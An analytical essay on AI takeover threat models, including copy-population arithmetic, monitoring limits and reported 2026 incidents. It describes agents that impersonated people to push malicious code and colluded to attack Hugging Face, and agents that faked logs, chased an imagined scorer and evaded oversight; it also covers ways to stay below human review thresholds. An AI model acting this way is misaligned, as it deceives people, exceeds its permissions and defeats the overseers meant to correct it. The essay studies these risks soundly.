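Impersonators rely on a false identity instead of an argument. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders about scams in which criminals build an online friendship or romance over weeks, then steer the victim into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and gained their trust. Many of these workers were trafficking victims who followed scripts and needed no previous experience. Their employers kept only promising targets, judged by wealth and signs such as loneliness. Criminals have laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, so ordinary competence, a script and careful selection can get some people to give up large sums.

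Gressel and colleagues told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week, but one partner was an AI agent and the other a human operator. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. If all 22 received both requests, about ten people complied with the AI and four with the human. The sample is far too small to give a reliable ratio, but the experiment lasted much longer than the usual 14 minutes. Commercial filters flagged none of the scam conversations, because each friendly message looks harmless on its own.

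A takeover would often need the help of a particular person, whom the AI could not choose for being lonely. An employee with access to important systems has colleagues, security training and sometimes a procedure for checking identities. In a UK AI Security Institute test, AI agents used false identities to pressure a software maintainer and failed. Impersonation is therefore a good substitute for persuasive skill when any victim will do, but a much weaker one when the AI needs a particular person.

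An AI could threaten particular people. The commenter who recommended bribery and blackmail expects AI to become vastly superhuman at persuasion because it could discover everyone's secrets, fears and desires. Finding secrets largely takes hacking and searching, which are mostly verifiable, so the ceiling would not prevent it. The threat can be one plain sentence. But a blackmailed person has a strong reason to seek help, and a victim who goes to the police gives defenders a lead. Threats suit a single act, such as opening a door, better than years of service.

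### Trust earned by success

An AI might also become influential by being right. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI assistant warns about an infrastructure bill. The politician ignores it, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. After several episodes like this, the assistant falsely claims that a longtime adviser is disloyal. A think-tank report and letters from constituents seem to confirm the claim, but the AI fabricated the report and some of the letters. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI supplies only weak arguments. The politician has no reason to doubt this warning more than the earlier, true ones.

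In the discussion under *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one commenter compares the AI to human technical advisers, who also exaggerate threats from their own field and have political biases. Democracies have survived these advisers, and the commenter expects AI to be similar unless it is superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making, or events become so strange that leaders can no longer understand them and have to defer. The author replies that human advisers could influence only a few decision-makers at once, and that those decision-makers still did most of the important thinking themselves. An AI could advise many offices and also summarise the documents that its users read, so it might not need to be especially persuasive.

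The commenter then objects to calling this "persuasion", arguing that if leaders follow the AI because it is competent, the problem is the temptation to defer to it. The commenter seems right about the language. The distinction matters in practice under the human-level ceiling, because a limit on persuasive skill doesn't limit how much trust an AI can earn through checkable work, such as writing excellent software and finding real security flaws.

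That reputation might not carry over to other questions. People who trust an engineer's calculations do not usually let the engineer choose the cabinet, and a leader could ask someone else whether to trust the adviser. People can still defer carelessly. Another commenter on the post cites a British police force that banned Israeli fans from a football match partly on evidence that an AI had invented, including a visit that never took place. The AI was not trying to persuade anybody. But someone caught the error, and the police chief resigned.

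The author suggests using AI systems with conflicting goals to expose one another's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one system coordinate across a government. Neither measure is certain to work, because different systems might collude, and officials who stop to check everything might lose out to rivals who trust their AI and move faster. Checking a claim about an adviser's loyalty is also slow, and no test settles it. A politician could check it more easily if the human staff still had their own sources and had not handed the reading of reports and letters to the same AI.

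## What numbers and speed can make up for

The human-level ceiling limits an AI's skill but not its speed or the number of copies that can run. An AI that only equalled the best human strategist might still beat a government by running a million copies of itself around the clock. How far this holds depends on which parts of strategy improve with more or faster workers.

### Karnofsky's population of copies

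Holden Karnofsky made the best-known version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He set aside why AI systems might turn on people and asked what would happen if they did. He assumed that the AIs would coordinate and could do any intellectual task about as well as a human working remotely from a computer. He concluded that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone without being cleverer than people, because they could come to outnumber humanity and control more resources.

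The numbers come from the difference between training an AI and running it. Training costs far more, so a developer that has just trained a human-level AI has enough computing power to run a great many copies. If training takes C arithmetic operations and one copy needs r operations per second, the same amount of computing will run

N = C / (31.5 million × r)

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Karnofsky set C at 10^30 and r at 10^14, which gives about 317 million copies. He put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6% of it, within the 5–10% that he quoted. They would also outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. If training took only four months, the same machines could run three times as many copies at once.

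Karnofsky took the framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra but changed some of its inputs. According to his footnotes, he assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. He also assumes that training uses ten times the computing that the report's central estimate makes available in 2036, the year in which he placed the first human-level AI. If running a copy takes as much computing power as the report's central estimate and his training figure stays the same, N falls to about 32 million. He notes that using all of the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his, though at a later date. His result could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

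A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* checked the ratio in another way. Developers train a language model on most of its data only once, so the same amount of computing can generate roughly as much text as the model was trained on, to within a factor of ten. The commenter largely came round to Karnofsky's view, but expected developers to run short of new data, after which the number of copies would stay about the same while their quality rose. By the commenter's method, the training run that Barak and Edelman imagined, equal to 500,000 years of human reading, would yield about 1/600 as many worker-years as Karnofsky estimated, though a year's reading is a loose measure of a year's work.

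Karnofsky expected the population to grow. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same machines, so their number might soon reach billions. Because people could switch the servers off, he argued that the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies might rent it for them. The AIs might also find security holes in a company's data centre and use the machines for themselves while appearing to do paid work. If people had already given them drones and other weapons to operate, they might defend a piece of territory.

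Karnofsky thinks restricting AI to a small share of the world's computers would not remove the danger, because an escaped copy could hack or rent the idle ones. He calls these routes speculative and gives no probability for any of them. Each needs hacking, secrecy or persuasion at a level that skilled people already reach, so a human-level limit on AI skill would not rule them out.

However, population alone doesn't determine who rules. The Incas vastly outnumbered Pizarro's 168 men and still lost their empire. As Karnofsky argues, a hostile AI might have an enormous amount of labour, but what this labour could achieve depends on the kind of work.

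### Agents running in 2026

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure for 2036, but it covers only one platform at one company and leaves out customers' agents. Anthropic also found that its model Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area of research and development it measured.

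*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's hardware could support. It projects shipments from 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits the production of AI chips, converts them into chips, and multiplies by the number of agents one chip can run. The hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

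So enough hardware for a population of roughly Karnofsky's size may exist nine years before his date. But the agents are not the human-level workers he describes, as the failures of Andon Labs' shop and café showed. Li and Bye count hours of work and don't assess its quality, though they note that it varies. They also count chips that belong to many companies and governments, whereas one developer initially controlled all of Karnofsky's copies. A hostile AI would have to take over other people's machines or persuade the AIs on them to join it.

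Those machines are also busy. In a May 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. An AI that diverted a tenth of a data centre's capacity would slow service for paying customers, some of whom would complain. Nobody has tested how long an AI could hide such a diversion.

### Many attempts and one good check

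Extra copies help most when a person or program can tell which copy succeeded. Suppose each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and a perfect verifier picks out any attempt that works. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises quickly with the number of attempts. If p is 5%, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 99.4% of the time, so an AI that fails 19 times out of 20 becomes almost perfectly reliable.

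Now remove the verifier. An AI that writes 100 plans for winning over a government will have about five good ones, but if it can't tell which they are and picks one at random, its chance is still 5%. Most strategic work lies between these extremes, because an experienced judge can tell something about a plan before anyone carries it out. If the judge passes a share a of good plans and a share b of bad ones, the chance that a passed plan is good is

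p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose five of every 100 plans are good, and a judge passes 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 plans, it passes four good ones and 19 bad ones, so about 17% of the passed plans are good. Writing 1,000 plans instead of 100 yields ten times as many passed plans, but still only about 17% of them are good. For 90% of passed plans to be good, the judge would have to pass only about one in 200 bad plans while still passing 80% of the good ones. Under the human-level ceiling, the AI's judgement of strategy is no better than the best expert's, and writing more plans doesn't improve it.

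In April 2026, Anthropic published an example of what copies can do when there is a score. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings in a common forum. They closed 97% of a measured performance gap, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Assuming the researchers worked normal weeks, the agents had around ten times as many working hours, so the result compares groups rather than individual skill. It is also the company's own account of its product. But the result fits the calculation, since each agent can see immediately from a measured gap whether an idea has helped.

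### Shared errors

Both halves of this calculation assume that the attempts are independent. But copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose that each attempt succeeds half the time on one in ten problems and always fails on the rest. The average chance of success per attempt is still 5%, but 100 attempts now solve only about 10% of problems.

The same thing happens to judges. If judges made mistakes independently, an AI could replace a verifier with a panel of them. Under the figures above, a plan that passed two judges would be good 46% of the time, and one that passed four would be good 93% of the time. But suppose 10% of bad plans are plausible enough to fool every copy, perhaps because the training data contains a common misconception about how officials behave. Even a panel of a million copies would accept those plans along with all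 the good ones. Every hundred plans would include five good ones and 9.5 plausible bad ones, so an accepted plan would be good only about 34% of the time.

For estimates, such as the chance that a general will refuse an order, statisticians have a simple measure of how much a crowd adds. If n equally accurate judges have errors with a correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

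independent judges. When ρ is 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent judges, and when ρ is 0.5 they are worth two. Human advisers share errors as well, but they come from different careers and countries and have often quarrelled with one another for years.

Some shared errors come from what the copies have read on the job rather than from training, and those are easier to avoid. In *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes from an industry event, the developer Clement Pang describes code-reviewing agents that had not seen the discussion behind the code and regularly spotted an option the original agent had not considered. Giving copies different information at the start can therefore make their errors somewhat more independent, though Pang's remark is a practitioner's impression from work that has tests. It wouldn't remove a misconception that all the copies learned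 in training. To catch one of those, a hostile AI could consult a different company's model or a human expert, at the risk that the outsider would report the plan.

### One attempt

A takeover attempt has a perfect verifier in one sense, because everyone finds out whether it worked, but the result comes too late to use. An attacker whose phishing email fails loses little and can send another, but an AI that openly tries to seize power and fails will face people who know its aims and control its power supply.

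Retries help even a skilled planner. If a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and one failure ends it, the plan works about 11% of the time. If the AI can try each step up to three times, the figure rises to 92%. Much of the early work of a takeover, such as breaking into systems or finding helpers, allows quiet retries, so large numbers would be a great advantage there. The later steps, when the AI has to reveal itself and face organised resistance, allow few retries or none.

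An AI could wait for a good moment, which takes patience more than brilliance. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which the rebels mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait for a real chance. Numbers help, since copies could watch thousands of possible openings and act on the best one. But a commenter on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argued that people would keep building other AIs in the meantime, any of which might move first and defeat the one that was waiting, and a clumsy early attempt by a weaker system could put everyone on guard. Another commenter answered that the AI might need to hide for only ten weeks, not ten years. How long it would need depends on how much it has to build, and neither commenter could show how much that is.

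### Speed

Thinking faster helps in ways that running more copies doesn't. A hundred copies can read a hundred reports at once, but they can't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before, as one copy thinking a hundred times faster can. In a contest, faster thinking also lets the AI go through several cycles of action and response before its opponent finishes one.

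The gain depends on how much of each cycle the AI spends thinking. If a cycle takes a thinking time t and a waiting time w, an AI that thinks s times faster finishes it in

t / s + w

Suppose an intruder in a computer network spends 50 minutes of every hour thinking and 10 waiting for machines to respond. Thinking ten times faster cuts the cycle to 15 minutes, so the intruder can make four times as many moves. In a negotiation with two hours of thought and 22 hours of waiting for a reply, even infinitely fast thinking saves only two hours a day. Most strategic work with other people is closer to the negotiation. Estimates for AI research also show large speed-ups in labour producing smaller speed-ups in progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers' step-by-step labour five times faster would double the pace of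 AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of something like fortyfold, about ten times the gain it had observed.

Where the cycles are short, speed can make up for a lack of foresight because it lets an AI correct its plans often, which weakens Barak and Edelman's case against long-range planning. Speed helps little with commitments that are hard to undo, such as telling an ally a secret. It probably also explains part of the AI's lead over elite debaters.

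Defenders who depend on human approval would suffer most. In IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026), Arvind Parthasarathi, the founder of CYGNVS, describes AI incidents that go "from zero to max in 90 minutes", which is less time than most committees need to convene. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne says agents will move too fast for a human to approve each step. Both work for companies that would benefit from more spending on such problems, and neither gives data.

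Automated defence can keep up with large numbers of fast AI agents. According to Mint, an online monitor at Anthropic checks every action by the company's internal agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Human attention is therefore the scarce part of this defence. A patient AI wouldn't have to fool the staff if its behaviour never looked bad enough to be among those 50.

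### Which parts of strategy they can replace

The table shows what extra copies and extra speed would add to five parts of strategic work, assuming each copy is only as good as the best human expert. The entries are judgements based on the calculations above, because no experiment has measured them together.

| Part of strategy | What more copies add | What faster copies add | What neither can supply |
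|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Thousands of officials, firms and records under study at once | News within minutes | Facts that nobody has written down or will tell |
| Devising plans | Many plans in parallel, including unlikely ones | More revisions before a deadline | Ideas beyond the model's reach |
| Choosing a plan | A better choice if there is a check, or if judges err independently | More thought for each choice | A trial of how people will really react |
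| Responding to events | A copy watching each opponent without sleep | Several moves for each of the opponent's | Quicker replies from people |
| Building trust | A personal contact for every useful person | Immediate answers | A long record of kept promises |

Numbers and speed would probably help a human-level planner most by allowing constant attention. A foreign ministry has a few excellent analysts and must choose which countries they cover. An AI could assign ten analysts of that standard to every legislator in the world. They would not retire or change jobs, and they would not forget what happened last year, provided their records worked better than Luna's did. No human institution could match the whole effort, even though a human expert could produce any one of the analyses.

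The necessity argument's fourth premise requires the AI to have more strategic skill than the best human groups. Copies of an AI under the ceiling might meet that standard together, even if no single copy surpassed the best human individual. How well their work combines depends on the third row of the table, because the group still has to decide which of a million competent analyses to act on.

### Owners, conspirators and managers

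Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* requires AIs to act together, and readers questioned this more than his arithmetic. One commenter expects companies to run most AIs and to use other AIs to watch them. An uprising would require AIs that want to coordinate and are able to. Karnofsky had suggested email as one of many ways for them to communicate, but the commenter pointed out that overseers could read the mail, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans. Karnofsky replied that nobody should take such effective oversight for granted, and that his post asked only what would happen if AIs did aim to defeat humanity. The commenter answered that whatever makes it easy for AIs to trust one another probably makes them easier to oversee too.

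The commenter's objection is strong for systems from different companies, which have no reason to trust one another's claims. It is weaker for copies of the same model, which may guess how the others would act without exchanging messages, though each would still have to rule out that it was in a staged test. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but cooperating on an attack for a few days does not show that agents could keep a plan secret for a year.

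A plan is harder to keep secret when more copies know about it. If each copy that knows has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million copies will reveal it, and with 300 million copies it is almost certain. A hostile AI would therefore have to tell only a few copies and give the others harmless-looking tasks, as it would with human helpers. Only a small fraction of Karnofsky's total could then do the most sensitive work. However, a revelation matters only if a person notices it, and people read very few transcripts.

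Another commenter compared the copies to slaves, whose revolts have historically failed because their owners took precautions, and said that billions of AIs would need some kind of government, which people could weaken. Someone else argued that copies sharing everything they know would act as one mind and would not need a government. Karnofsky instead compared the conflict to a collision between civilisations, which has often been disastrous for the losing side. None of these comparisons fits well. Enslaved people could not copy themselves, but their owners also could not read their thoughts or restart them with no memory of a conspiracy, as developers can with an AI they control.

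Managing many copies also takes work. If each supervisor can direct ten workers, a million copies need six levels of supervisors, more than 111,000 in all, and instructions can go wrong at every level. These problems are smallest for work that splits into separate pieces, such as searching a large program for flaws. A political campaign is harder to divide, because a promise to one ally may break a promise to another. Pang's software, as Wroblewski describes it, has to record which tasks block or conflict with others and prompt models that stop early because they mistakenly treat their work as finished. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A hostile AI could skip human review, but it would then need to do its own checking, which would be subject to the shared errors described above.

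### Hardware, rival states and defenders

The population also has physical limits. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post on how many human-level AIs the first developer could run, notes that if each copy needs a lot of computing, there may be too few to change the world much. Chips, power and data centres take months or years to build, and faster thinking doesn't do the physical work. Li and Bye warn that construction delays could hold back the hardware they counted.

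The 2036 scenario also mostly leaves out politics. If governments saw human-level AI as a decisive military advantage, the first developer would probably have rivals close behind it and soldiers guarding its laboratory. Its lead might last a year or two, a short time to find useful work for hundreds of millions of AI workers. Software and trading could absorb many of them, but medicines need trials and machines need factories, and regulators and competitors would slow both. This makes the rapid growth Karnofsky describes less likely, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a few million copies would still outnumber the staff of any strategic planning office. Rivalry could even help an AI, because a government that protected a data centre against foreign attack and gave it its own power supply would have built much of what Karnofsky meant by a headquarters.

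Defenders can have numbers and speed too. Most of the agents that Li and Bye project would be working for people, and a government with a hundred million loyal agents could watch for attacks as constantly as an attacker could plan them. Karnofsky considered this balance of power and thought it would not help if AIs collectively had their own goals and were willing to coordinate, because the defenders' agents would then join the other side. If those agents stayed loyal, his comparison would favor the defenders. An escaped AI running 100,000 copies on rented servers would face a thousand times as many defending agents and would need an advantage other than numbers.

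## Whether hacking and weapons would be enough

An AI under the human-level ceiling could still be superhuman at attack, because breaking into computers and parts of weapons research have good verifiers. If such an AI could gain lasting control through attack with only expert-level strategy, the necessity argument would be wrong. The events of 2026 provide much better evidence about how such a takeover could begin than about whether it could end in lasting control.

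### Four stages of an attack

A takeover by attack has to go through four stages: access, persistence, leverage and lasting control. The attacker first gains access to something valuable, such as a company's servers or a laboratory. Persistence means keeping that access while defenders look for the intruder. Leverage means using the access to change what people do, for example by threatening to cut off a country's electricity. The skill levels in the table are judgements based on what human attackers have managed.

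| Stage | By hacking | With weapons | Skill that seems enough | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Entering a network and taking charge of its machines | Getting materials, a laboratory or a command system | Expert, though AI may go well beyond it | Good for hacking, slow for laboratory work |
| Persistence | Staying in the network for months | Keeping a weapons project secret | Expert | Partial: the attacker can see that its access works, but not who has noticed |
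| Leverage | Threatening or disrupting services people depend on | Threatening to use the weapon | Expert at least, with some luck | None before the attempt |
| Lasting control | Holding on while people rebuild systems and cut off power | Holding on while people disperse or strike back | Unknown, and dependent on how much human labour the AI needs | None |

An AI can't fully test an attack in advance if the outcome depends on other people's decisions. It can confirm on a replica that a command stops a pump, but not how a government will respond when the real pumps stop. Ministers might negotiate, switch to manual operation, order the AI's data centre to shut down, or blame a rival country and retaliate against it. They will also change their plans after the first attack, so the AI learns little that it can reuse.

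Let a, p, l and c be the chances of getting through the four stages, each given success at the stages before it. The chance that the whole route works is

a × p × l × c

Perfect hacking would raise a and p to 1, so the route's chance of working would be l × c. If the four chances were 50%, 50%, 10% and 5%, which are invented numbers, the route would work one time in 800, and perfect hacking would improve that to one in 200. Better hacking might also raise l, since an AI that holds fifty power grids can threaten more than an AI that holds one. Whether hacking alone would be enough depends on how much it would raise l and c.

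### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over a company network using a simulation called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, starting with scouting the network, and AISI thinks it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025.

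A newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. This is weak evidence of improvement, because with ten attempts each, two equally good versions could differ by at least as much about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had finished it before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) reports that AISI's estimate of how long these abilities take to double fell from eight months as of November 2025 to 4.7 months as of February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than even the faster estimate predicted, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

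In these tests the agents pursued only the goals the testers gave them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, and couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results are strong evidence about whether a model can gain access to systems, but almost no evidence about whether it can keep that access.

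### Nineteen actions on the live internet

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The machine belonged to a hacking exercise that AISI had run 122 times with seven models. To see what the models could do at their best, AISI had left the internet connection open and turned off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

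In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files to strangers, one of whom grew suspicious and opened the file in an isolated environment. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

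The agent did all this to get the exercise's target, a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In some runs, faulty instructions had led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but in others it had everything it needed and still went beyond what was permitted. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

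The agent's technical work went better than its dealings with people. It could test whether an account or a file transfer worked, but not whether a maintainer would believe its invented colleagues. Its use of Tor to get around one website's restrictions also set off the alarm. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI thought several cases had been close, because people's vigilance had stopped the agent where no technical barrier reliably would have. AISI also couldn't tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

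### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of the year had happened two weeks earlier, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' logs. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained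 to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool an automated scorer that didn't exist. The ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30 to 40% of its tasks the specified flaw gives no way in, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit it because, having read the paper, they assumed that a scorer would read their logs and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was running no such check, so submitting the flag would have earned a perfect score. The agents instead spent days on schemes to get past the scorer.

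They were very capable attackers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single compromised server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but the successful ones together gave them a way through. Trial and error worked here because they could quickly tell whether each attempt had succeeded.

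The agents also organised themselves. One agent with a large budget handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Others acted as recruiters, urging agents with little budget left to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the group information. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began joined in, although their reasoning shows they recognised it as outside their task. This weakens the hope that copies of a model would fail to cooperate against their overseers' wishes. However, the coordination sometimes broke down into conflicts. Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the logs, and they warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

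The agents dealt poorly with the people working against them. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. When Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, one agent mistook the resulting error message for a sign of an overloaded server and decided to wait until it recovered. Some agents learned to fake entries in their own logs, and about 7% of the logs contain such fakes. This suggests a talent for concealment, but the fakes were small tests, and wherever the agents explained their reasons, they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than human investigators.

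### Alarms, and what survived them

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run but decided the run did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal store of software packages. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaw and resumed its hacking tests two days later. Agents then found another way through.

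Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't know whose. It used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The first models it tried refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker, so staff switched to a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, so even with AI help, the defenders needed days to learn who had attacked them.

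By then agents had also broken into more of OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, so they didn't need a permanent foothold.

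OpenAI still removed the agents. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, closed the message boards and began rebuilding the affected systems. This fits what METR found earlier in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which covered the internal models of four leading developers. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (copies running without permission), but couldn't make them withstand a determined effort to shut them down. The July agents were much better organised than that report might have led readers to expect, but they weren't trying to survive a shutdown, so the incident is a weak test of whether they could have.

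### Redwood's reading and its critics

Redwood Research considers the Hugging Face agents "score-seeking", meaning that they pursue a high score from whatever is grading them, regardless of instructions or side effects. Its researchers doubt that the agents had a hidden long-term plan, but they find the case alarming because the agents readily broke through real defences when this seemed to help their score. A more capable model with the same motive might get past society's defences against takeover just as easily. At some level of ability, its most reliable way to get a high score would be to take power from the people who could lower it. The researchers also expect score-seeking models to give people more warnings than a patient schemer would, because being caught later matters less to their goal.

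A reader of Redwood's blog accepted that narrow goals can be dangerous but objected to the step from this incident to takeover. In the reader's view, the public evidence showed extreme pursuit of a goal during one hacking test, but not a goal that lasts beyond the test or a drive for power. The reader considered score-seeking an interpretation of the behaviour, and called the path from there to takeover "a coherent threat model" that the incident did not prove.

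The objection has held up on the main point, since nothing in the detailed reports, which came out after the reader wrote, shows an agent wanting power for longer than its task lasted. The reports did support part of Redwood's reading, because the agents' obsession with an imaginary scorer is what we would expect from score-seeking agents. The agents wanted nothing from Hugging Face's staff and made no attempt at leverage, so the incident can't show whether they would have been any good at it.

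It does show a gap between two kinds of judgement. Hundreds of agents solved hard technical problems, where they could see at once whether an attempt had worked, but all of that effort rested on an unchecked belief about how someone else would judge them. An agent's run apparently ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't try one and see the score. An AI planning a takeover would have a similar problem predicting how governments would react, and a mistake would do it more harm because a government's reaction can end the attempt.

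Anthropic believes that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack about thirty targets, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the goals. An AI without superhuman strategic skill could also choose goals, about as well as a good human spymaster, but it might not have what the spymaster has, a state that can protect him when an operation fails.

### Threats and how governments answer them

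In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese: "This would be an international crisis." He also asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion. The computers would have recorded the same attack whichever country the model came from. Whether it led to an apology, a trial or a confrontation between two nuclear powers would depend on who people thought was responsible and how much they trusted them. An attacker could not learn which of these to expect by practicing on replicas.

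A threat works only if giving in looks better than refusing. Suppose that giving in would cost a government C and that the threatened damage is D. The government believes that the AI will cause the damage with probability p if it refuses, and with probability q even if it gives in. Giving in is then the better choice only if

C < (p − q) × D

If a government expects an 80% chance of attack if it refuses a demand and a 50% chance if it complies, it should accept only demands that would do it less than 30% as much harm as the attack. An AI that has broken into a power grid once can do it again, and nobody can check its promise to stop, so the chance of attack after complying will tend to be high. Criminals who lock up a company's files face the same difficulty, but they often get paid because they ask for a modest sum. Giving an AI permanent control would be about as harmful as a concession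 can be, so hardly any threat would justify it. Governments that expect further demands will also treat even a small demand as the beginning of a large one.

An AI might still ask for a little at a time, and it could estimate D well from inside the network it had entered. The other three quantities depend on what officials believe and value, so it would have to guess them as a human negotiator does. Expert negotiators sometimes guess right, so the ceiling doesn't rule out leverage by hacking. But the AI would have only ordinary human odds of success at the stage where a failure does the most harm.

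Quieter routes would delay this stage. An AI might hide inside the company that develops it, weaken the monitoring and help to build its successors while the company, and later governments, handed over more and more of their work. It would make no demands, so officials would have nothing to refuse until they already depended on it. This seems to be the strongest version of a takeover by hacking, and the July incident shows that its first steps are feasible. But the AI would have to go unnoticed for months or years, without ever knowing whether investigators had already found it and were watching. Long-serving spies have the skill this requires, though many spies have gone to prison because one colleague became suspicious.

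### Making a weapon

An AI with enough destructive power might not need to negotiate. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2025, examines the most extreme case, human extinction. According to The Sociable, RAND's researchers considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate, and judged current AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still cause great devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

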